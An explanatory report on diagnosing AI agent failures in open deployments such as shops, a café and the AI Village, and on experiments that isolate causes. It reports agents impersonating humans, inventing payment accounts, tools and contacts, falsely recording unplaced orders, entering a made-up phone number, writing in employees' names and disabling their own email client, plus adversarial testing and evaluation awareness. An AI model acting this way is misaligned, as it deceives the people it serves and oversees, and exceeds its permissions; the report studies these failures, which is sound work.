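# Which features of open settings produce agent failures that sandboxed tests miss

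## What open settings contain that sandboxed tests leave out

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email or changing a price, and ordinary software carries them out. Developers mostly measure agents in sandboxed tests, which are closed environments that reset after each attempt, with fixed tasks and usually automatic scoring. Since early 2025, a few groups have also put agents to work in open settings, where the agents act on real people, platforms or money that the experimenters do not fully control. These agents have run shops, raised money for charity and written to strangers, and they have failed in ways that the people running them did not expect. The causes of these failures are hard to identify because open settings differ from sandboxed tests in several ways at once, and because the same model might have failed the same way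 in a sandboxed test.

### The parts of an agent

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, defines an agent as a system, powered by a language model, that can plan and take actions towards a goal over multiple iterations. The iterations matter most here. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To make it act, a program sends it instructions and the history so far. The model outputs a request to use a tool, such as a web search, and the program runs the search, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. This loop continues until the task ends or somebody stops it. The prompts, tools, memory system and scheduling code around the model make up the scaffold.

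Every model has a context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. An hour's conversation fits in it, but five weeks of running a shop does not, so the scaffold has to drop or compress older history. The agent then needs persistent memory, meaning notes or files that it writes and rereads in later sessions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave its shopkeeping agent note-taking tools for this reason. OpenClaw, the open-source scaffold in the study by Shapira and colleagues, gives the model files containing the agent's personality and operating instructions at every turn. It also keeps a long-term memory file and daily logs, and prompts the agent to save anything important before compressing the history. The agent can edit all of these files, including its own instructions.

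An agent that sets a price on day thirty usually runs on the same model as on day one, with different text as input. The open setting affects the agent's behaviour only through that text or the occasional screenshot, so an angry customer, an empty bank account or a broken website has no effect until some trace of it reaches the context window.

### What a sandboxed test holds fixed

An ordinary, invented example is a test of an airline's customer-service agent, which must change a booking under a written policy. A second language model plays the customer from a short script that describes who the customer is and what they want. The booking system is a copy that always responds. The conversation ends after a few minutes, and a program scores the agent by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one. Everything then resets, so the next attempt starts with no trace of the last.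 This design lets a tester repeat the task hundreds of times, compare two models on equal terms, and know that a difference in score does not come from a customer's mood.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard benchmarks favour tasks that a tester can specify precisely, grade automatically and run cheaply over a short time, and that the resulting scores can be too high or too low. Scores are too high when developers train on tasks that closely resemble the test, or when the real job is messier than the test version. They are too low when a capable agent fails because of something incidental, such as a rate limit, an unreliable button or a CAPTCHA (the puzzle that websites use to keep bots out). Platform problems like these therefore occur in tests too, but a tester who finds one can remove it, while a shopkeeper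 using an agent cannot.

The boundary between sandboxed and open settings is not sharp. Claude Plays Pokémon was a 2025 livestream in which an Anthropic model played a video game for weeks. Kapoor and colleagues count it as sandboxed, but the agent spent about 80 hours stuck in one part of the game. Vending-Bench, a test by the evaluation company Andon Labs, has agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Shapira and colleagues ran their agents on isolated virtual machines, which a security engineer would call sandboxes, while twenty real people tried to trick the agents. These mixed cases show that the properties of open settings can occur separately. This makes it possible to trace a failure by isolation, which means reproducing it with one property present and the others absent or held fixed.

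### Six features

Kapoor and colleagues treat openness as a single dimension of an evaluation, alongside its duration, the number of tasks, the role of human helpers and the method of judging. This is a sensible way to classify evaluations, but it is too coarse for diagnosing failures, because openness covers problems as different as a rude customer and a crashed website. The six features below divide it more finely.

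- *Runtime* is the time an agent spends on one assignment, in open settings often weeks or months. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease for the San Francisco shop that its agent runs, and hopes to keep the agent there for all of it.
- *Memory* is text that the agent itself wrote in an earlier session and now relies on. Anthropic's shopkeeper could keep the shop's balance and projected cash flow in notes, to check later.
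- *People* are humans whose words nobody scripted. An Anthropic employee asked the shopkeeper, half in jest, for a tungsten cube, and a run of orders for metal objects followed.
- *Platforms* are websites, apps and services that somebody else operates, and that can change, refuse or break. An agent that wants to send a message through Gmail has to find the right buttons on a page that Google designed for humans.
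- *Money* means funds that real people or firms gain or lose through what the agent does. The agent in the San Francisco shop holds a card on an account that started with $100,000.
- *Outcomes* concern the outcome signal, the information from the world about whether an action worked, such as a sale or a complaint; in open settings it tends to be sparse and late. A shop that charges $48 for a $25 book gets no error message, only (perhaps) a few weeks in which nobody buys it.

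Some of these features often occur together. An agent that works for weeks needs notes, so long runtime nearly always brings memory with it, and a sale provides both money and an outcome signal. In principle, a tester can still separate them, for example by handing a month-old notes file to a fresh agent, or by giving an agent's simulated customers play money to spend and delaying reports of every sale.

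### How the field runs worked

Project Vend, phase one, ran in Anthropic's San Francisco office from 13 March to 17 April 2025. An agent on Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a shop made up of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, all of them Anthropic employees, over the workplace chat service Slack. Customers paid through the payment app Venmo. The customers and the web search were real, but the supply chain was staged. The agent's email tool could not send real email, and its messages to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project. Nobody made this apparent to the agent. Andon Labs employees also restocked the shelves. Anyone diagnosing the agent's failures should also know that the experimenters had told it that it was using email when it was in fact using Slack.

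Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) lists many changes in phase two. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 replaced 3.7, and the agent got new instructions, a customer database, an inventory that showed what each item had cost, a web browser, payment links and reminders. A second agent acted as chief executive and set targets, and a third designed merchandise. The business spread to New York and London, and reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* got an installation in their newsroom to attack as they liked. The agent still had no payment interface, so it always had to check with a human before a purchase. The team kept altering the architecture, and Anthropic concedes that no clean line separates the phases, so the better results of phase two cannot be credited to any single change.

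Andon Labs ran similar machines elsewhere, seven by late August 2025, in the offices of AI companies and their neighbours, with more than 500 users. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company's staff placed orders on request, handled refunds by hand, and held back at least one email after reviewing it. A daily scheduled message prompted each agent to reflect on its goals. Other language models monitored the agents for misbehaviour, and staff could read notes that the agents believed were private. On most days, several customers in every office tried to fool the agent, and Andon Labs accepts that this may make the setting less realistic. A discount that an agent gives to a determined AI engineer is weak evidence of what it would give to an ordinary customer.

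The AI Village, a project of the group AI Digest, has run since April 2025. According to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, each agent gets its own Linux computer, full internet access, a Google workspace and a group chat with the other agents. Every one to four weeks the organisers assign a new open-ended goal, such as raising money for charity. By December 2025 the Village had seen 19 models and 16 goals. The agents worked two hours each weekday at first and about four later, so a goal that lasted weeks amounted to between 20 and 80 hours of activity. Each model had only one instance, with one accumulated memory, so, as Tekofsky points out, it is impossible to tell whether a habit comes from the model or from that instance's memory.

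Two conditions in the Village changed along the way or held only in part. Outsiders could talk to the agents in the chat during the first goals; midway through the third, a contest between online merchandise stores, the organisers closed the chat to humans. After that the agents mostly met people as recipients of email, readers or buyers. As for money, the agents collected about $2,000 in real donations and made about $200 in real sales, but Tekofsky describes no budget for them to spend. (A budget was in fact one of the things that OpenAI's model o3 hallucinated.)

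Andon Market, which opened in San Francisco in April 2026, removed much of the staging found in sandboxed tests. Andon Labs gave an agent named Luna a storefront, internet access, $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. The Observer reported that Luna started on Claude Sonnet 4.6, found contractors on Yelp and hired two full-time workers. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) also lists banking, bookkeeping, security cameras and shift planning among its duties. Humans remained involved. The workers are formally employees of Andon Labs with guaranteed pay, so a bad month for the shop does not reduce their wages. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that a guardrail system compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the company. It also reports that Luna was running on a newer model, Claude Fable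 5, by July, and that human staff reviewed and carried out its one dismissal.

Press accounts of the shop's finances conflict. In mid-September, etailment reported that just over $60,000 of the budget remained after five months, but Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays *The New York Times*, had the shop "down $62,000" after four. A loss-making shop could hardly have recovered the difference in a month, so one of the two probably confused the balance with the loss. Under either account the shop is losing real money, although Andon Labs pays the bill of about $20,000 for the model itself.

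Its sister project, Andon Café in Stockholm, opened in mid-April 2026 under an agent named Mona. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes how Mona worked through the lease, the food registration and the landlord's approvals, negotiated with suppliers and managed two baristas over Slack. Fortune (2026) reported that Mona had also recruited a barista through its own phone interviews. This run involved more institutions than any other, including wholesalers with ordering deadlines, a bakery and city officials. Mona had less money than Luna, "$21,000-plus" according to an Andon Labs figure cited by PC Gamer, but that limit may not have been firm. *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*, from the Israeli news site ynet, reports about $38,000 of spending and $9,000 of revenue in the first months. The starting budget and revenue together could not have covered that spending, so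 Andon Labs presumably added funds. The café also changed models partway, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Shapira and colleagues set up the Agents of Chaos study in February 2026 to find weaknesses in AI agents. Six agents, four on the open-weights model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, ran around the clock on virtual machines, with access to Discord (a group-chat service) and real email accounts. They had unrestricted access to the command line and could rewrite their own instructions. Twenty AI researchers tried to break them for two weeks. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that this setup departs from OpenClaw's security recommendations, which warn against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly.

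Two details of that run limit how much running "around the clock" can explain. OpenClaw wakes its agents every 30 minutes to look for work and lets them schedule their own jobs, but the agents rarely used either feature to pursue a goal, and humans initiated most of what they did. Before an upgrade on 10 February, scheduled jobs also often failed to run. That failure shouldn't be counted as a platform fault, because the scheduler is part of the scaffold.

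### Which features each run had

The table sets the runs beside the invented airline test.

| Run | Runtime | Memory | People | Platforms | Money | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical sandboxed test | Minutes to hours | None after the reset | Simulated user | Working copies | None | Immediate score |
| Project Vend, phase one | Five weeks | Notes | Anthropic staff | Partly: real search, Slack and checkout; no real email or outside wholesaler | Partly: real customer payments; supplies through Andon Labs | Quick replies, slow profit |
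| Project Vend, phase two | Months | Notes, customer database, reminders | Staff in three cities, reporters | Mostly: real browser, no payment interface | Partly: human check before purchases | Quick replies, slow profit |
| AI Village, chat open | Weeks, two hours a weekday | One lasting memory per agent | Public in the chat | Live internet | Real income, no budget described | Mostly late |
| AI Village, chat closed | Weeks, three to five hours a weekday | One lasting memory per agent | Email recipients, readers, buyers | Live internet | Real income, no budget described | Varies with the goal |
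| Andon Market | Months | Yes | Staff, applicants, shoppers | Live services, bank | Yes | Late |
| Andon Café | Months | Yes | Staff, customers, officials | Live services, suppliers, authorities | Yes | Late |
| Agents of Chaos | Two weeks | Editable files and logs | Twenty researchers, mostly adversarial | Discord, real email | None described | Mostly quick replies |

The table is mainly useful for ruling out causes, because a feature that was absent from a run cannot have caused a failure in it. Late deliveries from an outside supplier cannot explain what the shopkeeper did in phase one, because there was no outside supplier. Losing real money cannot explain the destructive commands in Agents of Chaos. Outsiders in the chat cannot have talked Village agents into sending emails with invented claims in the last months of 2025, because the chat had been closed to outsiders since the spring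 or early summer.

An agent's beliefs about its setting can shape its behaviour whether or not they are true. The phase-one shopkeeper had no real wholesaler, but it had every reason to treat the wholesaler as real. The table therefore excludes effects that need the real thing, such as a refused card or a supplier with its own interests, but leaves open the effects of an agent's taking a staged thing for real. The opposite error also happens. Late in 2025 Gemini 3 Pro, working in the Village on the live internet, referred in its reasoning to the date "in this simulation". This is a case of evaluation awareness, a model's belief that it is under test, and it means that a feature can be fully present in the world and still have little effect on the agent.

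### The surprises to explain

In this report, a surprise is a reported failure that the people running the agent had not expected.

- The Project Vend shopkeeper claimed to be a human who would deliver orders in a blue blazer.
- The same agent gave stock away, and went back to discounts within days of announcing their end.
- It told customers to pay into a Venmo account that it had made up.
- In phase two the shopkeeper and its chief-executive agent exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" through the night.
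- An Andon Labs vending agent on GPT-5 described in detail an ordering tool that it did not have.
- In the AI Village, o3 and GPT-5 left their assigned goals for spreadsheets, sometimes for weeks.
- A contact list of 93 people that o3 had invented cost the whole Village more than eight hours.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro kept misclicking, took itself to be trapped and published a plea for help.
- Claude agents in the Village emailed strangers about partnerships with charities that did not exist.
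- Luna forgot the attendance policy it had written, as Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*.
- Mona missed its wholesaler's deadlines five times and wrote to city officials in employees' names.
- An agent in Agents of Chaos disabled its own email client to protect the secret of someone who was not its owner.

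## Checking what happened, and whether the setting is to blame

To find the cause of one of these surprises, investigators first need to know what the agent did, in what order, and what text the model received before each action. Most of the surprises became public as anecdotes, which rarely include these details. Two simpler explanations, a weak model and a poor scaffold, are also worth testing before investigators blame customers, money or weeks of runtime.

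### Rebuilding the event

The scaffold's log is the best source. A complete log contains the model's input and output at every turn, along with each tool request and its result. An investigator can work backwards from the damage to the first turn where the agent wrote something false. If a customer never received an order, the investigator might trace the complaint to the agent's promise of delivery, and that promise to a false claim in the agent's notes that it had bought the item.

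Asking the agent what happened is no substitute for checking. A model asked to explain last week's order bases its answer on what is in its context window now, and the order may have dropped out days ago. The answer will probably sound reasonable whether or not the order is still there. For example, Andon Labs' vending agent, running on GPT-5, described in detail an ordering tool that did not exist.

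Notes are better evidence, because the agent wrote them closer to the time, but they can be wrong from the start. Fortune described an Andon Labs agent named Vendo that was handling dozens of requests before a conference. It noted that it had procured items when it had not, then ordered everything the night before. Someone reading only the notes would suspect a slow courier, but the supplier's confirmations and the bank statement would show that the items had not yet been ordered. Agents that can edit their own files may also overwrite the line that misled them, so the scaffold should save a dated copy of the notes after each session.

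Kapoor and colleagues say the transcripts of long tasks can reach hundreds of millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which is too long for anyone to read in full, and warn that automated analysis can miss things too. An investigator who already knows the failure has an easier job because they can search for every mention of one supplier or customer, but this search won't show how often the agent did the same thing without harm.

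### What people did, and what the agent ran on

The next step is to list every human intervention in the run: restarts, hints, edited instructions, approvals, manual purchases and withheld messages. Some interventions hide failures. When Andon Labs' staff stopped an email before it went out, the recipient's inbox showed nothing unusual. Others change the agent's later behaviour, as when Anthropic's team took back control of Project Vend after the shopkeeper had announced that an employee was its elected chief executive.

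The investigator also needs the exact model version and the scaffold's settings on the day of the failure. Even the model can be hard to identify from outside. In late April, Business Today (2026) noted that some reports said Andon Café's agent ran on Anthropic's Claude and others said Google's Gemini. The agent's instructions matter as much. According to Associated Press' *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026), the agent, Mona, was initially told to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the operational details alone, and ask for new tools if needed. An investigator who finds that Mona lacked a tool should therefore check whether it asked for one.

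### What counts as an open-world evaluation

Kapoor and colleagues come closest to providing a manual for keeping such records. They use "open-world evaluation" to mean a long, messy, real-world task that evaluators judge by studying a few runs closely, and they give five criteria for recognising one. The agent works with live users, services or platforms. The task would take a person days or weeks. There is only one task, or a small set. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. The evaluators rely on in-depth reading of logs instead of a single score. No single criterion is decisive, so a sandboxed run can qualify by meeting the other four.

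In the essay version of the paper, Kapoor and colleagues accept that each such evaluation has a sample size of one. They also accept that the field has no standard way of running them, so two groups can set nominally the same task and get results that can't be compared. The variation between runs of one agent can exceed the difference between two agents, so these evaluations can't rank models. Repeating an evaluation a year later is also a different test, because the internet changes. A single success shows that an agent can do the task, but one success or failure gives little evidence of how it would do on a typical attempt.

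They recommend stating what ability the run measures, documenting every intervention, analysing and publishing the logs, monitoring the agent in real time, doing dry runs first, and reporting the cost. Almost every published evaluation they surveyed had neglected at least one of these. Publishing logs lets outsiders check the analysis and look for things the experimenters overlooked, though it doesn't make a run repeatable.

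Kapoor and colleagues use this method to find the best an agent can do, so they let humans clear incidental obstacles out of its way. Someone tracing a failure needs to know how those obstacles affected the agent, and can use the list of interventions as evidence about the setting. A run with many interventions may be weak evidence of how the agent copes alone.

### The app that an agent published

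Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on their own task, building a simple iPhone app and getting it into Apple's App Store. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 on the OpenClaw scaffold, with a virtual Mac, an email account and accounts with Apple and the code-hosting site GitHub. Setup took about eight hours of human work and $50. Two dry runs, which stopped before contacting Apple's reviewers, exposed several faults in the scaffold. In the real run, the agent took 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

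Humans stepped in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or the equipment. For example, Apple blocks simulated clicks in its login security dialogs, and OpenClaw's background process crashed once and needed a restart. Kapoor and colleagues count the crash as an infrastructure failure rather than an agent failure, and flag this as a judgement call. Their choice is fair for measuring the model, but a business relying on the agent would still have been without it until somebody noticed the crash.

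The agent caused the fifth intervention when it could not find the login credentials that the team had given it for the Apple account. It asked for help, and a team member suggested reusing the ones it already had. The agent then searched its memory and found a stored access key in the expected place, which let it continue without logging in. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the agent could still use the account but had lost track of its own state during a long task. They could only conclude this because the log includes the recovery, and it remains unclear whether the model or the scaffold was at fault. A simple check would be to write the key's location into one of the files that OpenClaw gives the model at every turn. If the lapse then stopped with the same model over the same ten days, a small change to the scaffold would have been enough to prevent it.

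Nobody stepped in to fix the other error, because the team found it only in a later review. Apple's form asked for a phone number, and the agent entered a made-up one from a range reserved for fiction. Apple approved the app despite the fake number, a sound switch that does nothing, and a store screenshot with visible formatting errors, so its approval is weak evidence of a good outcome.

The agent invented a phone number even though it was willing to ask for help with credentials. The team's instructions may have contributed, as well as the form, which is part of a platform that the team did not control. The team had told the agent that it was under evaluation and that avoidable requests for human help would count against it. Kapoor and colleagues think this may have pushed the agent to hide its need for help, though they say it's hard to be sure. They describe the credentials request as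 the earlier of the two events, yet the recovered key let the agent resume monitoring Apple's review, a job that began only after it had filled in the forms. If the phone number came first, the agent did not stop asking for help partway through, and it may have started asking only when it had no other way forward. The published logs should settle the order. For very little money, a tester could also check whether the line about human help affects the same model's behavior by giving it a copy of the form with and without that line.

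The run's cost, about $1,000, also had more than one cause. Building and submitting the app took $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. Apple's slowness was part of the setting, but the team chose to have the scaffold prompt a check every five minutes instead of at OpenClaw's default of every thirty. At first the checks cost $35 an hour, or nearly $3 each. Partway through, without being told to, the agent began handing the checks to subagents (helper agents with a short history of their own) and keeping shorter daily notes. The cost fell to $3 an hour, although Apple was no faster.

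### Changing the model or the tools

Once it is clear what happened, the most informative easy experiment is to keep the setting and change the agent. For example, Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' post on the opening of Andon Café, in which Mona, the café's AI manager, ordered 120 eggs "even though the café has no stove". When the staff objected, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The cause could be a model with poor common sense, or a manager that has never seen the kitchen and has no list of what is in it. Adding an equipment list to Mona's instructions, with the model and the café unchanged, would help to tell these apart.

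It is easy to read too much into the result of such an experiment. If a newer model stops ordering useless stock, the old model's weakness was necessary for the failure, but the setting may have been necessary too. The old model might have ordered sensibly in a sandboxed test with a tidy list of equipment and a supplier that rejects odd orders. If the failure survives the change of model, the setting is more likely to be a cause, but so are the scaffold both models shared and any habits they have in common.

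Both inferences also assume that only one thing changed. In the field runs, that has seldom been true.

### Project Vend: fewer discounts, several possible reasons

In phase two of Project Vend, a new chief-executive agent, Seymour Cash, had to approve the shopkeeper's financial decisions. Anthropic reports that after Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved.

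Anthropic doubts that the shopkeeper needed a boss. It suggests that the shop may have started making money in spite of Cash, the boss agent, which ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots. Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Both give up the whole price, while a discount gives up only part of it, so some of the generosity may have shifted from discounts to refunds and credits. These figures are counts, not rates. Phase two added machines and cities, so the number of refunds could have grown with the business, and the share of revenue that the agent gave away would be a better measure.

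Several changes besides the newer model could have cut the discounts. The inventory now showed costs, which makes a loss-making price easier to spot, and Anthropic credits the new prompts with helping to curb unwise discounts. Anthropic also made the agent check price and delivery time with its research tools before quoting either for any new product request. Prices went up and promised waits got longer, and Anthropic ranks the procedure among its most effective changes. It also concedes that its employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals, which was a change in the setting. The 80% fall in discounts could therefore come partly from fewer people asking for them.

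The shop's money-losing weeks largely disappeared, so something worked, but there is no more evidence that better models fixed the problem than that procedures did. Better evidence could come from the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, where reporters tested both the phase-one and phase-two set-ups, so the agent changed while the place and much of the crowd stayed the same. Kapoor and colleagues report that the reporters still got the agent to give everything away. This is a weak sample, but it suggests that the phase-two changes had not removed the vulnerability, and that calmer customers in Anthropic's offices had hidden some of it.

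### Andon Café: a new model in the same shop

Andon Café in Stockholm looks like a cleaner comparison, because the premises, the job and at least one of the baristas stayed the same when Andon Labs replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.5. Andon Labs made the swap to compare how the new model ran the café, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), an account of a June visit.

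The café's losses are nearly useless for comparison. In May, the Associated Press reported sales of more than $5,700 since the opening, with less than $5,000 of the original budget left. In June, a screen on the café's wall showed 18,486 kronor left of a starting 300,000. At the exchange rate PYMNTS used in May, that starting sum is about 100,000 kronor more than the original budget, and Andon Labs had probably added the difference by then. The drop of 281,514 kronor from the starting sum also roughly matches the gap between ynet's figures for spending and revenue.

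Little of that loss can be attributed to either model's decisions. The screen's count began on 15 March, a month before the café opened, and Associated Press reported that much of the original money went on one-time setup costs. PYMNTS mentions a deposit of $13,000 among Mona's first tasks. If the deposit came out of the budget, it accounts for most of the "over $16,000" that Futurism said the agent burned through, and any competent manager would have paid it too. GPT-5.5 then took over a café that was already set up but had very little cash. The café remained unprofitable after the swap. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and that on many days the model cost at least as much to run as the café took in. With so few customers, careful ordering could hardly produce a profit,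 though the agent may be partly why there are so few, since it leaves much of the menu out of stock.

The swap does provide some evidence about behaviour. Kajetan Grzelczak, a barista whom Mona hired while it ran on Gemini, told Nextgov/FCW that the manager used to be relaxed, answering whenever and not pushing. On GPT-5.5 it counted stock down to the box and asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns and whether anyone had tried to sell them some. The café and the work were the same, so the model is the most likely reason. But the account was also almost empty by June, and a model told to make a profit may push harder for sales when it sees a balance close to zero. One barista's memory of one change isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

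Some faults attributed to GPT-5.5 may also not be its own. The June article describes a 5 a.m. Sunday delivery to a locked café, whose driver had neither key nor door code. PYMNTS had already reported a 5 a.m. delivery in the café's first two weeks, under Gemini, for which a barista came in on his day off. These may well be the same delivery. The fault that clearly belongs to the later period is the shortage the reporter saw in person, when most of the menu was unavailable and Mona had not ordered any cinnamon buns. Under Gemini, the best-known ordering mistakes were over-orders, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a tiny café.

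Andon Labs calls the café a "controlled experiment", and it does control a lot, including the employment contracts. To test the model, it would also need a second café or a return to Gemini for a few weeks, and a better measure than profit, such as duplicate orders. In its first two weeks, Mona placed ten separate orders with one supplier of disposables within 48 hours, which cost $106 in delivery fees. Business Today reports that Mona works in cycles of roughly 30 minutes and is inactive in between. An agent that starts a cycle without a list of its open orders might well order again, whichever model it runs on. If duplicates continued under GPT-5.5 on the old scaffold and stopped once every cycle began with that list, the scaffold would be the better explanation. If they stopped after switching to GPT-5.5 alone and came back with Gemini, the older model would be the main cause.

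## How to isolate one feature, and how many runs it takes

If a failure persists after testers change the model and repair the scaffold, the next experiment is to change one feature of the setting and keep the rest the same. Testers can remove the feature from the field run, look for a period when it was accidentally absent, add it to a sandboxed test, replay recorded events, or copy the agent's saved state and continue it with and without the feature. Each method also changes something else, so the choice depends mostly on which side effect does the least harm.

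In a hypothetical example, a shop agent promises customers that their orders will arrive tomorrow, although it never placed them, and its notes list the orders as placed.

### Changing the field run

To find out whether the notes matter, the shop's owner could wipe them every night while keeping the customers, suppliers and money real. If the false promises stop, the notes were probably necessary for the failure in that shop. But the agent would also lose its price list and record of open orders, and the new mistakes this causes may hide the effect of the wipe.

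Time is the other confound in a before-and-after comparison, because anything else that changed that month, such as customers no longer asking about delivery, can be mistaken for an effect of the wipe. The usual solution is random assignment. Andon Labs, for example, could have wiped the notes on three of its seven machines, chosen at random, and left the other four alone. An owner with only one shop could alternate weeks with and without notes, though an order placed one week may arrive the next.

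Accidental changes recorded in old logs allow a similar comparison without new runs. For example, when the AI Village closed its chat to outsiders during the store contest, the same agents went on pursuing the same goal without strangers talking to them. But every agent lost the outsiders at once, which left none for comparison, and the contest was also nearer its end. Operators also tend to change things after a bad week, and a bad week is often followed by a better one whatever they do. The most useful accidental changes have causes unrelated to the agent, such as a payment outage that affects one shop out of seven.

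### Adding the feature to a sandboxed test

A tester can also start from a sandboxed shop in which the agent behaves well and add the false notes. Runs are easy to repeat, the tester can randomly choose which ones get the notes, and mistakes don't delay a real customer's parcel. But the test is less realistic, because a simulated user may be more patient than a real one, and a model that believes it is being tested may behave differently.

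Adding only one feature is also hard. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, tested three models on small office tasks, some of which include irrelevant material. In one database task, the agent has to combine two of four tables. In a variant with more irrelevant tables, it needs three of six. If models fail more often on the variant, the cause could be the extra irrelevant table or the harder query. This hardly matters for Roig's purpose, which was to see how models fail, but a tester who wanted to measure the effect of irrelevant tables would keep the two-table query and add only tables it doesn't need.

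Length is also hard to isolate. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, measure a task's length by the smallest number of actions that could complete it, which is eight for their example of buying headphones online. They lengthen tasks either by inserting necessary steps or by stringing several tasks together. Inserting steps isolates length better, because stringing tasks together also makes the agent switch between goals and check that it hasn't undone earlier work. Neither method produces tasks that come close to weeks of runtime.

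To explain the failures, Wang and colleagues had a language model read the finished runs and assign causes from seven categories. Its labels agreed well with those of human experts on 40 runs. But readers can agree on a label and all be wrong about the cause, because a transcript shows only what happened before the failure. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) found less agreement about where runs went wrong. Judges from different model families picked the same faulty step in only 21 of 57 cases. The newest judges also flagged mistakes in most of the successful runs (8 of 10 and 10 of 10), and a mistake that is about as common in successful runs as in failed ones can't explain a failure by itself.

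### Replaying recorded events

Replaying recorded events lets a tester use real events without waiting for them to happen. In ReLiveGym (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents work through weeks of recorded news, market prices and Reddit posts on a simulated clock. They can see only what was public at the simulated time. The clock moves forward when the agent chooses to wait, and events unfold whether or not the agent is watching. A tester could use a similar set-up to delay every outcome signal by a week while leaving the rest of the record unchanged.

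For the shop, replay would mean sending the original customers' messages to a fresh agent. This works until the new agent quotes a different price and a customer's recorded "thanks, I'll take two" no longer makes sense. Replay therefore suits agents that mostly watch, such as the news monitors in ReLiveGym, better than agents that bargain. Replay can still be enough for a single decision. *What Could the Agent See at 19:05?* (2026) describes how to rebuild what one person could see at a chosen moment by looking up stored data, without using a model, so that two agents can face an identical situation.

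The recorded events may also be in a model's training data. Jin and colleagues use only data from after 1 March 2026, which is later than the known training cutoffs of the models they tested. Someone replaying Project Vend on a newer model can't take that precaution, and the model's training data may well include accounts of the blazer incident.

### Continuing a saved copy

Copying is usually the most informative design when the scaffold allows it. The tester saves everything just before the failure, including files, databases, notes and conversation history, then continues some copies with the false line in the notes and others without it. All the copies share the same history, so the tester doesn't have to repeat the weeks that led up to the failure.

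Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames a failure on an agent's history should back the claim with this kind of test. They name four edits, which a tester could apply in the shop by correcting the false line, presenting the same line as a message from the supplier, replacing the notes with harmless text of equal length, or planting a false line in notes that had none. The harmless text is meant to separate the effect of the notes' content from the effect of their length.

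Copies of a saved state first need to be checked against the original run, not just against each other. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tool calls failed at random. They ran a fixed script instead of a model, so any difference had to come from the environment. Five copies of each state always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the environment's position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed. Once this was included, every copy matched the original. Final grades never differed, so these mismatches might not matter for a comparison of success rates, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether they change a model's behaviour.

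Testers may be unable to repeat a run exactly when the model runs on a provider's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to one such model, and the answers never matched in four comparisons. Testers therefore have to continue each copy many times and compare failure rates.

Experiments that isolate one feature also need a placebo, because restarting an agent can be enough to make it succeed. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) collected 62 failed runs in a simulated retailer's back office and asked models to repair each run by replacing one action. The original agent then continued from that step five times with the repair and five times with its own action. The best model's repairs raised the success rate by 51 percentage points. When *ReplayRCA* instead repeated the agent's own action at a random step, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time without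 any repair. From the first irreversible action, such as a refund, the same runs recovered only 3.5% of the time, partly because *ReplayRCA* had kept only failures that rarely recovered there. Since the success rate can depend on where the agent restarts, a control that restarts from a different step than the repair is a poor comparison.

Canale and Soulis accept that a step whose repair rescues a run need not be the earliest cause of the failure. In one of these runs, an agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Replacing the email at step 43 led to success in five of five continuations, against one of five for the placebo. Making the agent look up a particular order at step 34 also helped, leading to success in three of five, against none for the placebo.

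In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) redraws a step instead of correcting it, by having the same model choose again from the same history and then continuing the run. But this also redraws every later step, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter because the agent gets another chance at the decisive one. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which redrawing still changes the outcome. So far Shah has validated the method only on artificial cases with known answers. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a candidate step and re-executes what follows. These methods find the turn at which a run went wrong. To isolate a feature, the investigator still has to find what had entered the context window by that turn, such as a note, a customer's message or an error page, and edit it.

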